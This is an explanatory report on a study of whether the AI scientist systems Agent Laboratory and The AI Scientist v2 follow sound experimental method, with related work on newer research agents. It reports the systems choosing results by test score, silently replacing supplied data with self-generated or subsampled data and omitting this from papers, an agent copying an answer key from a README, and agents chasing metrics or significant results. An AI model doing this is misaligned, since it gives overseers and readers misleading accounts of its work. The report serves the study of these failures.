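# Hidden pitfalls of AI scientist systems: benchmark choice, data leakage, metric misuse and selection bias

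## What is an AI scientist system, and which errors did the study look for?

An AI scientist system is software that plans a study, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper, with little or no human help. It is built on language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text and generate text and computer code. Most of these systems do machine learning research, where an experiment needs only a computer.

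Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, all at Carnegie Mellon University, published *The More You Automate, the Less You See* in September 2025 and revised it that December. They tested whether two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow sound experimental method, looking for four errors: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, metric misuse and post-hoc selection bias. The clearest failure was post-hoc selection bias. When choosing which of several experiments to report, both systems tended to pick those with high test scores, even when the other evidence was against them. Their choices of datasets and metrics were often arbitrary, and The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy datasets. Neither system trained on test data, but both sometimes substituted data they had generated themselves and did not disclose this in the paper. An automated auditor detected such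 errors far more often when it had the logs and code than when it had the paper alone.

### From a prompt to a paper

A user gives an AI scientist system a prompt, which may name only a topic or may specify a question, datasets and a measure of success. The system then calls a language model many times, with different instructions, to propose a hypothesis, design and code the experiments, and draft the manuscript. Ordinary software runs the generated code and feeds the output or error message back to the model. Some systems add a simulated peer review at the end.

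Agent Laboratory comes from the chip maker AMD and Johns Hopkins University. As Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Laboratory*, describe it, the system takes a research idea from a human and goes through literature review, experimentation and report writing in a fixed order. Language models play the parts of a PhD student, a postdoc, two engineers and a professor. The student and the postdoc agree on a plan in dialogue, and the engineers write the code that prepares the data. A module called mle-solver then handles the experiment:

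- It writes a program and runs it. If the program crashes, it tries up to three repairs.
- A language model gives each working program a score from 0 to 1 for how well the code and its output match the plan.
- The module keeps a pool of the top-scoring programs, draws one at random, edits or rewrites it, and scores the new version.

A second module drafts the paper, and three simulated reviewers grade it. Depending on their scores, the system either stops or returns to an earlier step. A human can check the work after every step or let the system run alone once it has the idea. On papers the system wrote without help, the simulated reviewers gave an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave 3.8. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.9.

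The AI Scientist v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several academic partners, needs only a broad topic to start. Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) how it generates ideas, checks them against a literature database and then runs experiments in four stages. It first builds a minimal working prototype, then tunes the settings, then carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see how much each contributes.

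Within each stage, the system builds a tree. Each node is one complete attempt, with a plan, a script, results and plots. If the script crashes or the plots are misleading, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it in a new branch. If the attempt works, the system may refine it in further branches. Several branches run in parallel. A language model chooses which working node to build on, based on the scores, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of a stage, the model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage. The system also repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds to report an average and a spread.

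Agent Laboratory scores each run separately and builds on the high-scoring ones, while The AI Scientist v2 compares the candidates side by side and picks one. Luo and colleagues call both mechanisms the reward function. It matters because a reader of the finished paper may see none of the attempts it didn't select.

### AI-written papers in peer review

By the time of the study, papers from such systems had already passed peer review. Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. No human had edited it, but people had picked three ideas out of about forty, run each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. The workshop's standard for acceptance was also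 fairly low. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a later paper on The AI Scientist, puts its acceptance rate at 70 percent.

The successful manuscript contained the kind of flaw that Luo and colleagues looked for. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that roughly 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The reviewers' criticisms that they report concern the motivation, the single type of network and the narrow range of tasks, but not the overlap.

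Other systems had similar success. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), reviewers accepted three of four papers that Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, produced with varying amounts of human input. Zochi, from the company Intology, got a paper into the main conference of ACL 2025, a top venue for language research.

The systems have since become stronger and more common. *The AI scientist arrives* (Ying, 2026) notes that *Nature* published The AI Scientist in 2026. Its successor uses coding agents, which are language models that write, run and debug code on their own for long stretches. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes many of these agents working in parallel under a controlling program, either as a researcher's assistant or alone. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper produced in the assistant mode.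 *ScientistTwo*, by Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google Cloud, reports that their autonomous system beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83 percent release their code but only 38 percent release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

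### The four errors

All four errors concern how machine-learning researchers evaluate a method. They usually do this on a benchmark, a dataset with a fixed scoring rule for comparing methods, and they divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. The researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and adjust its settings. They keep the test set aside and use it once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new data. That estimate is reliable only if nothing about the test set has influenced the earlier choices.

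*Inappropriate benchmark selection* means picking datasets on which a method will look good instead of harder or more representative ones. For example, developers might test a spam filter only on crude, decade-old spam.

*Data leakage* means that information from the evaluation data reaches the building or tuning of the model, so that the score overstates how well the model generalises. If a hospital's dataset holds several X-rays of each patient, and some of a patient's images land in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Luo and colleagues tested mainly for one blunt form of leakage, the use of test data during training. (A summary of a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, gives the result as positive. The paper reports the opposite, with the individual runs to support it, and is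 the better guide.)

*Metric misuse* means reporting the measure that makes a method look good instead of the one that fits the research goal. Suppose one card payment in a hundred is fraudulent. A detector that never flags a payment is 99 percent accurate but catches no fraud, so a paper that reported only accuracy would be misleading.

*Post-hoc selection bias* means trying many candidates and reporting the one with the best result, without correcting for the choice. Suppose a team trains 50 models, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and scores them all on 1,000 test examples. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' mistakes are independent, the highest score will typically be close to 83 percent, and a team that reports only that model will report a gain of about three points that is due entirely to chance. The version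 of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* listed by the NeurIPS conference calls this error "positive result bias".

Leakage and selection bias overlap, since both let the test set shape the final result, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a broad definition of leakage would include repeated testing. But an auditor can find test data in a training loop by reading the code of a single experiment. Selection bias can arise even when each experiment is sound on its own, so detecting it requires the record of all the attempts.

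### Why the study needed an invented task

Testing a system for these errors on well-known datasets would have given ambiguous results. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, quite possibly including the datasets and published solutions, so a suspiciously high score might come from memorization rather than a fault in the experiment. If a system picks an easy dataset, the reason could be that it is easy or that it is widely used. Real tasks also often allow several defensible metrics, even if they are not equally good. Someone predicting house prices can have sound reasons to prefer the average error over the average squared error, or the reverse, so the choice of metric alone doesn't prove why a system made it.

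Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning (SPR), for which they controlled the data, the difficulty and the metrics. Each example is a string of tokens, and each token has one of four shapes (triangle, square, circle, diamond) and one of four colours (red, green, blue, yellow). A hidden rule accepts or rejects the string. The rule joins several conditions by a logical AND, so a string must meet every one of them. The conditions come in four kinds:

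- shape count, such as "exactly three triangles"
- colour at a position, such as "token 4 is red"
- parity, such as "the number of squares is even"
- order, such as "the first triangle comes before the first diamond"

Take the rule "the number of squares is even AND token 4 is red", and this string of six tokens:

▲ red, ■ blue, ● green, ■ red, ▲ yellow, ◆ blue

The string has two squares, an even number, so it meets the first condition. Its fourth token is a red square, which meets the second, so the label is "accept". If the fourth token were a green square, the second condition would fail and the label would be "reject". The label would also be "reject" if the fourth token stayed red but the blue square became a blue circle, because the string would then have only one square and fail the first condition.

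The AI scientist system is not given the rule. It receives labelled strings, a script that loads them, and instructions to design an algorithm, train it on the training set, tune it on the validation set and report its performance on the test set. In most of the experiments these sets held 20,000, 5,000 and 10,000 strings; the smaller datasets for the benchmark experiment held 2,000, 500 and 1,000. Accepted and rejected strings were equally common before any labels were deliberately corrupted, so random guessing scores about 50 percent. The task can be easy, and a simple baseline that weights how often each token occurs reached 95 percent on one clean version.

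The system also receives a "state-of-the-art" (SOTA) baseline, the score it should try to beat. No earlier research on SPR existed, so Luo and colleagues set these scores themselves. They could also flip a known share of the labels, which limits the accuracy that can be expected without cheating, or build two equally appropriate metrics. They replaced the benchmarks' names with random letters and shuffled the list so that a system couldn't choose benchmarks by name or position.

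The drawback of this control is that SPR has no literature, users or practical purpose, so a system has little basis for judging which dataset is representative or which metric matters. A human researcher might also choose arbitrarily in that situation. The protection against memorised answers weakens over time because Luo and colleagues have published their code and data, and a language model later trained on them may have learned the task.

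### The models behind the two systems

Luo and colleagues ran both systems with each system's default language models, with one exception. The AI Scientist v2 originally used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code, but Anthropic deprecated that model on August 13, 2025. The researchers replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini, which is cheaper and strong at coding.

Because of the substitution, the study tested a slightly different system from the one whose paper passed review at ICLR. Each result also applies to a particular combination of software and language models. If a system makes up a dataset because that is quicker than loading the real one, the fault may lie with the language model, and a newer model might not repeat it. But if the developers built the system so that its reward function receives the test scores, a better language model would not change that.

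## Do the systems choose benchmarks and metrics for good reasons?

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both choose their benchmarks before they run any experiments. When Luo and colleagues tested this choice, Agent Laboratory mostly picked the benchmarks at the top of the list. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy datasets, but only when it was given a SOTA baseline for each one. In a separate experiment on metrics, the systems showed no clear tendency to report the more flattering number, though neither chose its metrics on any evident principle.

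### Four datasets out of twenty

The benchmark experiment used 20 SPR datasets, which Luo and colleagues arranged in order of difficulty. Each step increased one source of difficulty (the complexity of the rule, the length of the strings, or the size of the vocabulary of shapes and colours) without reducing the others. They grouped the datasets into five tiers, from easy to extreme, and hid the tiers from the systems.

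The researchers gave the systems only each dataset's scrambled name and a SOTA baseline, which was higher for easier datasets. They listed the datasets in a new random order for every run and instructed the systems to pick four. In a second condition, they removed the baselines.

They ran Agent Laboratory 1,000 times in each condition and stopped each run after data preparation, because a pilot study had shown that the system kept its benchmarks from then on. With baselines, it made a selection in 945 runs and took the first four datasets on the list in 779 of them (82.4 percent). Without baselines, it took the first four in 738 of 927 runs (79.6 percent). A system choosing four of the 20 datasets at random would take the first four about once in 4,845 runs. The difference between the conditions is small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that the baselines affected Agent Laboratory's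 choices.

This habit did no harm in the experiment because the datasets were listed in random order, so the first four were a random mix of easy and hard ones. Outside the experiment, such lists are rarely in random order. If a search tool puts the most popular or the oldest datasets first, a system with this habit will test on those.

Language models show the same tendency in other tasks. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models, given 160 candidates, picked mainly from the front of the list, and that smaller models did so most strongly. The pattern remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models weren't just favouring low numbers. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), language models chose promising materials from a pool. On a dataset of steels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked almost nothing beyond the first 100 places,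 while Gemma 4 31B picked from more of the list. The bias was much weaker when the models saw the candidates in small batches. Agent Laboratory's bias may therefore come from its language model and not from the software around it, and showing the model a few datasets at a time might reduce it.

For The AI Scientist v2, Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 research ideas in each condition and ran none of them. An idea includes a plan for the experiments, which the finished paper generally follows. Although the prompt required a choice of benchmarks, only 350 ideas named any when the baselines were visible, and 308 when they were not. The choices fell into the five tiers as follows:

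| Difficulty | With baselines | Without baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Without baselines, the choices don't differ detectably from an even spread (p = 0.31). This isn't evidence of good judgement, because any rule that ignores difficulty would give the same result, including taking the first four from a shuffled list. With baselines, the choices lean towards the easy tier far more than chance would explain (p < 10⁻³⁰).

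### Was the preference for easy datasets cherry-picking?

The baselines clearly changed what The AI Scientist v2 chose. The reason is less clear, because a scrambled name and one score gave the system so little information. A careful system could in principle have used the loading script to open the datasets and compare them, but The AI Scientist v2 could not do this because the researchers stopped it at the idea stage.

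The prompt also included an instruction to justify the benchmarks by their characteristics and by "how they align with your algorithm's strengths". A system that follows this instruction will look for datasets on which its method should do well. The wording was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the shift by itself, but the system could act on it only when it had the baselines. However, the project's objective, also stated in the prompt, was an algorithm that generalises across different vocabulary sizes, string lengths and rule complexities. A selection with nearly half its datasets in the easiest tier is a poor test of that.

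It is also unclear whether choosing easy datasets made the system's results look better. The system was prompted to demonstrate improvements over the baselines, and the high baselines on easy datasets leave little room for improvement. A system aiming for large gains would have reason to prefer low baselines, while one that aimed for high absolute scores, or treated a high baseline as a sign that the dataset was learnable, would prefer high ones. The system also chose extreme-tier datasets more often than standard or hard ones, which may be because some ideas combined easy and extreme datasets to show a range. This is a guess, since Luo and colleagues don't report which datasets the system chose together.

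The paper's introduction also claims that the systems avoid benchmarks on which their own methods happen to perform well. This experiment could not show that, because every run ended before the system had trained anything, so it had no results to base such a choice on. The web summary of Kasirzadeh's talk errs in the other direction by stating that the two systems "cherry-pick easy benchmarks". Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, and The AI Scientist v2 showed one only when it had the baselines.

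### Choosing among real datasets

Luo and colleagues deliberately removed the names and reputations that real datasets have, but some evidence suggests that familiarity matters a good deal when it is present. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a chain of language-model agents. The agent that wrote the code kept using popular libraries and standard data formats, even when instructed otherwise. When told to handle the particular fields of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, it loaded generic "Prompt" and "Response" columns instead. Trehan and Chopra then left datasets and libraries unspecified until the execution stage, when they supplied documentation, but the agent often went back to familiar versions after an error.

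Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the quality of these choices in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*. They gave seven language models the task, related work and method from each of 300 published papers, and asked them to design the experiments. The models were much better at deciding which experiments to run than at choosing datasets for them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best overall, scored 4.62 out of 5 for its supplementary analyses but 2.01 for its datasets and 2.54 for its metrics. No model reached 3 on datasets, metrics or methods for comparison. Web search made no significant difference to the total score for five of the seven models, and GPT-5.2 did worse with it.

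These scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat. The judge, GPT-5.2, compared each plan with the design in the original paper, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Still, the models did better at choosing experiments, which the same judge scored against the same papers. The way developers build the systems may be part of the problem. *AgentExpt* (2025) notes that end-to-end research systems, including Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, generally have no systematic step for finding suitable datasets and rival methods.

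### Two metrics that can disagree

For the metric experiment, Luo and colleagues invented two equally suitable measures, so that a system would have no scientific reason to drop one. Each is a form of accuracy in which more varied strings count for more. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) weights every string by the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4, and colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) weights it by the number of different colours:

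- SWA = total shape weight of the correctly classified strings ÷ total shape weight of all strings
- CWA = total colour weight of the correctly classified strings ÷ total colour weight of all strings

Take a test set of four strings:

| String | Shape weight | Colour weight |
|---|---|---|
| A: ▲ red, ■ red, ● red, ◆ red | 4 | 1 |
| B: ▲ red, ▲ blue, ▲ green, ▲ yellow | 1 | 4 |
| C: ▲ red, ■ blue, ▲ red, ■ blue | 2 | 2 |
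| D: ● green, ◆ yellow, ■ red, ● green | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a model gets only string A wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 75 percent. Its SWA is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60 percent, and its CWA is (4 + 2 + 3) ÷ 10, or 90 percent. If it gets only string B wrong, its SWA is 90 percent and its CWA is 60 percent.

The researchers created this kind of disagreement by corrupting labels in the test set. In the "shape-flip" condition, they reversed the labels on 30 percent of the strings with all four shapes and on no other strings. Even a model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly then appears to misclassify the strings with reversed labels. Strings with all four shapes carry the greatest weight in SWA, so SWA falls further than CWA. The "colour-flip" condition did the same to strings with all four colours, which made CWA fall further than SWA.

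The simple token-weighting model scores about 95 percent on clean data by either metric. After the shape flip, its SWA was 68.0 percent and its CWA was 71.5 percent. After the colour flip, they were 66.6 and 61.6 percent. The gaps between the two metrics are modest, but the SOTA baseline given to the systems was 70 percent, so under the shape flip this model would beat the baseline on CWA and miss it on SWA. A researcher with those results might be tempted to leave out the SWA.

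The order of the metrics in the prompt could also affect the choice, so the researchers tried both orders. They ran each system ten times in each of the four conditions and recorded which metrics it reported on the test data:

| System | Listed first | Lower metric | SWA only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | SWA | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | SWA | CWA | 10 | 0 | 0 |
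| Agent Laboratory | CWA | SWA | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | CWA | CWA | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | SWA | SWA | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | SWA | CWA | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | CWA | SWA | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | CWA | CWA | 0 | 7 | 3 |

No run of either system reported CWA alone.

### Arbitrary or deliberate?

When the prompt listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the corrupted labels pushed SWA below CWA. If it had been choosing the metric with the higher score, it would have reported CWA in those ten runs. According to the logs, it chose SWA while planning, before it had any scores to compare. Luo and colleagues therefore call the choice arbitrary and find no evidence of deliberate misuse.

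Order doesn't explain everything, though. When CWA came first, Agent Laboratory never reported it alone, as it would have if it simply took the first metric it saw. It reported both metrics in all of those runs except three under the colour flip, where it left out CWA, the lower of the two. We would expect this pattern from selective reporting, and it didn't occur in the ten matching runs under the shape flip. But with ten runs on each side, a difference of three to none would arise by chance about one time in five.

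The small number of runs also limits the reassuring result. If a system dropped an unflattering metric in one run out of ten, ten runs would contain no such case about 35 percent of the time.

The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. It reported only SWA in two runs, both under the shape flip, when SWA was the lower figure. In the other 16 runs, or 40 percent, it reported neither and used other measures, such as the F1 score (which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds), the training loss, or one it devised itself. This was partly because the prompt called for "metrics like" CWA and SWA, which leaves room for others. Further down, however, the prompt required the final test performance on "the provided metrics", and training loss doesn't measure test performance.

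The finding of no deliberate misuse is weakest for these 16 runs, because Luo and colleagues don't report whether the substitute metrics made the results look better than SWA and CWA would have. Their count also covers only which metrics appeared, not whether the reported values were correct. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) treats this as a separate error, misattribution, in which a run did produce the number but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run.

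### When nobody supplies the metric

Newer agents still have trouble choosing metrics. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent software and language model, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 tasks drawn from published science. An automated judge read the code, logs and reports from all 800 runs. It found "metric misalignment", meaning metrics that fail to reflect the research objective, in 68.1 percent of the runs. This was among the ten most frequent problems for every combination.

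In one case, the published study measured the error of a quantitative prediction. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 instead reported the gap in technology adoption between small firms of different sizes, with a rank correlation and a significance test. Its analysis was clean and honest, but the numbers it reported could not be used to answer the question behind the task.

The 68.1 percent figure should be treated with some caution because the agents were given only the state of the field and an unresolved problem, not the published outcome. Some of the "misaligned" metrics may therefore be reasonable answers to a loosely stated question. Fei and colleagues checked their judge against human experts on 50 runs and found good agreement overall, but they don't report agreement on misaligned metrics separately. Unlike the SPR experiment, their study uses tasks with a real scientific purpose,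 so it is possible to judge whether a metric fits that purpose.

Agents that are given a metric can raise the score without doing the work it was meant to measure, as Fei and colleagues found on the 30 tasks that came with an explicit target. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a milder version in an industrial setting, where an agent optimised the metric it had and never questioned it. Reporting several metrics, explaining in the instructions why each one mattered, and having a person check the results between runs all reduced the problem but did not solve it. The agent could change the training settings but not the evaluation criteria, so the people running it had to notice when the metric had stopped measuring what they cared about.

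## Do the systems keep test data out of training and out of the choice of results?

Luo and colleagues ran 40 projects to test whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 train on test data. They found no cases, although Kasirzadeh said otherwise in a talk about the study. In seven of the projects, the system used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. Test scores also influenced which result each system selected. This can inflate the reported score by an amount that depends on the number of candidates and the size of the test set.

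### A ceiling on honest scores

To detect training on test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the labels of 20 or 30 percent of the SPR strings. No rule predicts the flips, so even a model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will score only about 80 or 70 percent. Only a model that has seen the test labels can do clearly better. The idea comes from "dissemination noise", a technique for screening out p-hacked results, which are picked from many analyses because they are statistically significant.

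The systems had no information about the flipped labels. In half of the runs, the flipped labels were only in the validation and test sets, and in the other half they were in the training set too. The design worked as intended in one Agent Laboratory run, for example, where the model trained on clean labels and scored 99.6 percent on the training set but 79.8 percent on both the validation and test sets.

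Each system did five runs in each condition. A dagger marks the runs in which Luo and colleagues found that the system had used a subset of the data or a dataset of its own:

| System | Ceiling | Flipped labels in | Test accuracy in the five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 80% | all three sets | 77.7, 50.2, 49.8, 49.8, 53.6 |
| Agent Laboratory | 80% | validation and test | 79.8, 59.1, 70.6, 73.7, 50.2 |
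| Agent Laboratory | 70% | all three sets | 66.0†, 50.4, 67.4, 69.0, 69.0 |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | validation and test | 71.0†, 53.2, 69.5, 56.0, 69.7 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | all three sets | 78.6, 79.5, 80.3†, 78.6, 78.6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | validation and test | 77.3, 100†, 100†, 77.3, 79.9 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | all three sets | 97.5†, 70.0, 100†, 69.8, 69.6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | validation and test | 69.9, 67.5, 69.6, 69.5, 69.6 |

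Agent Laboratory often failed at the task, scoring below 60 percent in nine of 20 runs, when guessing would give 50. The AI Scientist v2 usually came within three points of the ceiling, but never reported its training or validation accuracy.

### Where the 100 percent scores came from

Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97 and 100 percent because the system had taken a subsample or generated new data instead of loading the full datasets. The scores still counted as evidence of leakage under the rule that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, since a model can't score that high on the real test set unless it has seen the labels.

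In these four runs the system almost certainly used new data, because a subsample would still contain flipped labels. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, even a sample of only 20 strings would have about a 1 percent chance of containing none. Data that the system generated itself would have no flipped labels, so a model could label every string correctly.

Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, using a subset of the data in the one that scored 71.0 percent and a synthetic dataset in the one that scored 66.0 percent. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Agent Laboratory did not mention the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left such changes out of its papers too. The 66.0 percent score is below the ceiling, so it would not have made a reader suspicious.

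Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores and doesn't enforce the intended procedure, but they didn't test this explanation. The set-up may also have encouraged the behaviour, because the SOTA baseline that the systems received was the ceiling, which they could beat only by luck, by leaking test labels or by changing the data. Substitution might be rarer when the baseline is beatable. But The AI Scientist v2 also made up datasets in some cases where its research idea hadn't named any, so an unbeatable baseline can't be the whole explanation.

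### How much leakage could pass unnoticed?

The test can only detect fairly heavy leakage. When a fifth of the labels are flipped, a perfect model's score on 10,000 test strings has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The 80.3 percent in the table is therefore unremarkable, since a perfect model would score at least that high more than 20 percent of the time. The 71.0 percent isn't strong evidence either, because scores on a subset vary more. On 1,000 strings, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points.

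If a model has learned the rule perfectly and has also memorised the labels of 400 test strings, its expected score rises from 80 to 80.8 percent, which is only two standard deviations. A weaker model, with an accuracy of 70 percent without leakage, could memorise the labels of a third of the test set and still score only 80 percent. The 80 percent ceiling is therefore least informative for Agent Laboratory, whose models were often weak, and the finding of no leakage there depends more on reading the code.

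The test also can't detect leakage that doesn't involve the test labels, such as rescaling the data with averages that include the test set. This gap probably matters less. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets with three model families, and found that using labels or directly reusing test examples inflated results the most and the most consistently.

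Human researchers also let test data leak into training, so they are not a safe standard of comparison. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports about 650 published papers affected by leakage across many fields, and calls this a vast underestimate. The crudest form of leakage still occurs with newer agents. Fei and colleagues describe one run in which the agent copied an answer key from a README file and never read the training data. Some agents that build machine-learning models do check their solutions for leakage between training and test data, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026).

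### Information from the future

Leakage can also occur when the training and test sets are strictly separate. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build models to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. In the main experiments, the prediction was made at admission, but the synthetic records included facts that no one knows at that point, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed. These variables help to predict death as much on the test set as on the training set, so the leak can't be detected from the test score. A hospital using the model on a new patient would not have them.

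The researchers told the agents to maximise AUROC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. In September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each selected at least one leaking variable in all ten runs. When the researchers also told them to make the prediction at admission, using no later information, neither agent selected a leaking variable in any of ten runs. A smaller check with Claude Fable 5.1 found no leakage under either instruction.

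In the first condition, nobody had told the agents when the prediction would be made, so they broke no explicit rule. Bao and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a badly specified objective. A simple selection procedure without a language model chose the same kind of variables, so the pressure to choose them comes from the score. Still, a competent medical statistician would ask about the time of prediction before building anything.

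An explicit instruction may not always prevent leakage. In August 2026, an older DeepSeek model still leaked in nine of ten runs after receiving the instruction, and GPT-4o in four of ten, though the full records of those runs no longer exist. Zero leaks in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 31 percent.

Leakage is hard to detect from AUROC. On real records of about 430,000 admissions, leaking variables raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, which is more sensitive to performance on rare outcomes, by 0.38. A more reliable safeguard was a program that traced each variable to its source and rejected any that wasn't available in time. It caught leaks even after the researchers renamed the columns, whereas a filter based on column names failed. But the program doesn't check that the declared sources are correct, and independent clinicians haven't yet validated its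 rules.

### Five candidates with their test scores reversed

To test for post-hoc selection bias, Luo and colleagues examined whether test scores affect which result a system chooses. They had each system carry out 20 research projects on clean SPR data and log every attempt. From each project they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.

They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. Candidate 1 still had the best training and validation scores but now had the worst test score, and candidate 5 had the opposite. They presented both versions to the system's reward function, which scores or compares experiments, ten times per project. That gave 200 choices in each condition:

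| Candidate (by training and validation) | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, the original and reversed columns would differ only by chance. The AI Scientist v2's choices changed most. It never chose candidate 5 in the original condition, but chose it in almost half of the trials once that candidate had the highest test score. Agent Laboratory still chose candidate 1 more often than any other, so other evidence had more influence on its choices. Its reward function rates how well the code and output match the plan, and the reversal changed neither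 the plan nor the code.

The published significance tests (p < 10⁻¹⁰ for Agent Laboratory and p < 10⁻³⁰ for The AI Scientist v2) treat the 200 choices as independent, but each set of candidates came up ten times, so the p-values may be too small. Even so, the effect is not limited to one or two projects. Agent Laboratory's choices of candidate 1 fell from 157 to 87, which must involve at least seven of the 20 projects, although its 20 choices of candidate 5 could all come from two. The AI Scientist v2's 98 choices of candidate 5 must come from at least ten projects.

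Preferring a high test score can be reasonable, because the test set had twice as many strings as the validation set and so measures accuracy more precisely. A large gap between the two scores would also make a careful researcher look for a bug, but the systems couldn't do that here because the reward function could only evaluate the candidates it received. A system makes an error when it uses the test set to choose a method and then reports the same test score as an estimate of performance on new data.

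### How much does choosing the best score inflate it?

The reversal experiment measures how strongly test scores sway the choice, but not how far published scores are too high. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. As in the earlier example of 50 models, suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 80 percent and the candidates make their errors independently. On a test set of n items, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n), which is 0.4 points for 10,000 items and 1.8 points for 500. The best of five such scores lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it. The expected inflation is then:

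| | 10,000 test items | 500 test items |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Best of 100 | 1.0 points | 4.5 points |

With five candidates and 10,000 test strings, as in the experiment, the inflation would be about half a point. The invented datasets inflated scores much more, to 20 to 30 points above the ceiling. Selection becomes a serious problem when a system tries many candidates on a small test set, and many machine learning benchmarks are small.

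Real candidates are often variants of one method and fail on the same items, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores is 0.75, the inflation halves. It is also smaller when one candidate is enough better than the others to win anyway. Repeated refinement can increase the inflation, because a system that keeps editing the program with the best test score can gradually adapt it to that test set. The number of candidates in the final comparison then understates how often the test set has influenced the result. Rerunning the winner with new random seeds, as The AI Scientist v2 does, averages out luck in training but not luck in the test items, because the items stay the same.

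Developers can prevent this by giving the system no access to the test set. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026) did so for two image-classification tasks. Their agents proposed and coded new versions of one part of a network, and the framework chose among them using only development data.

### Searching for a significant result

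Much research outside machine learning has no test set and usually relies on the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. When there is no real effect and the researcher fixes the analysis in advance, the p-value is 0.05 or below only about 5 percent of the time. That rate is no longer guaranteed if the researcher chooses the analysis after looking at the data.

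In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 lowest at 54 percent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88. Someone who ran independent tests on such data and reported only the smallest p-value would need about 15 tests to reach 54 percent and about 76 to reach 98.

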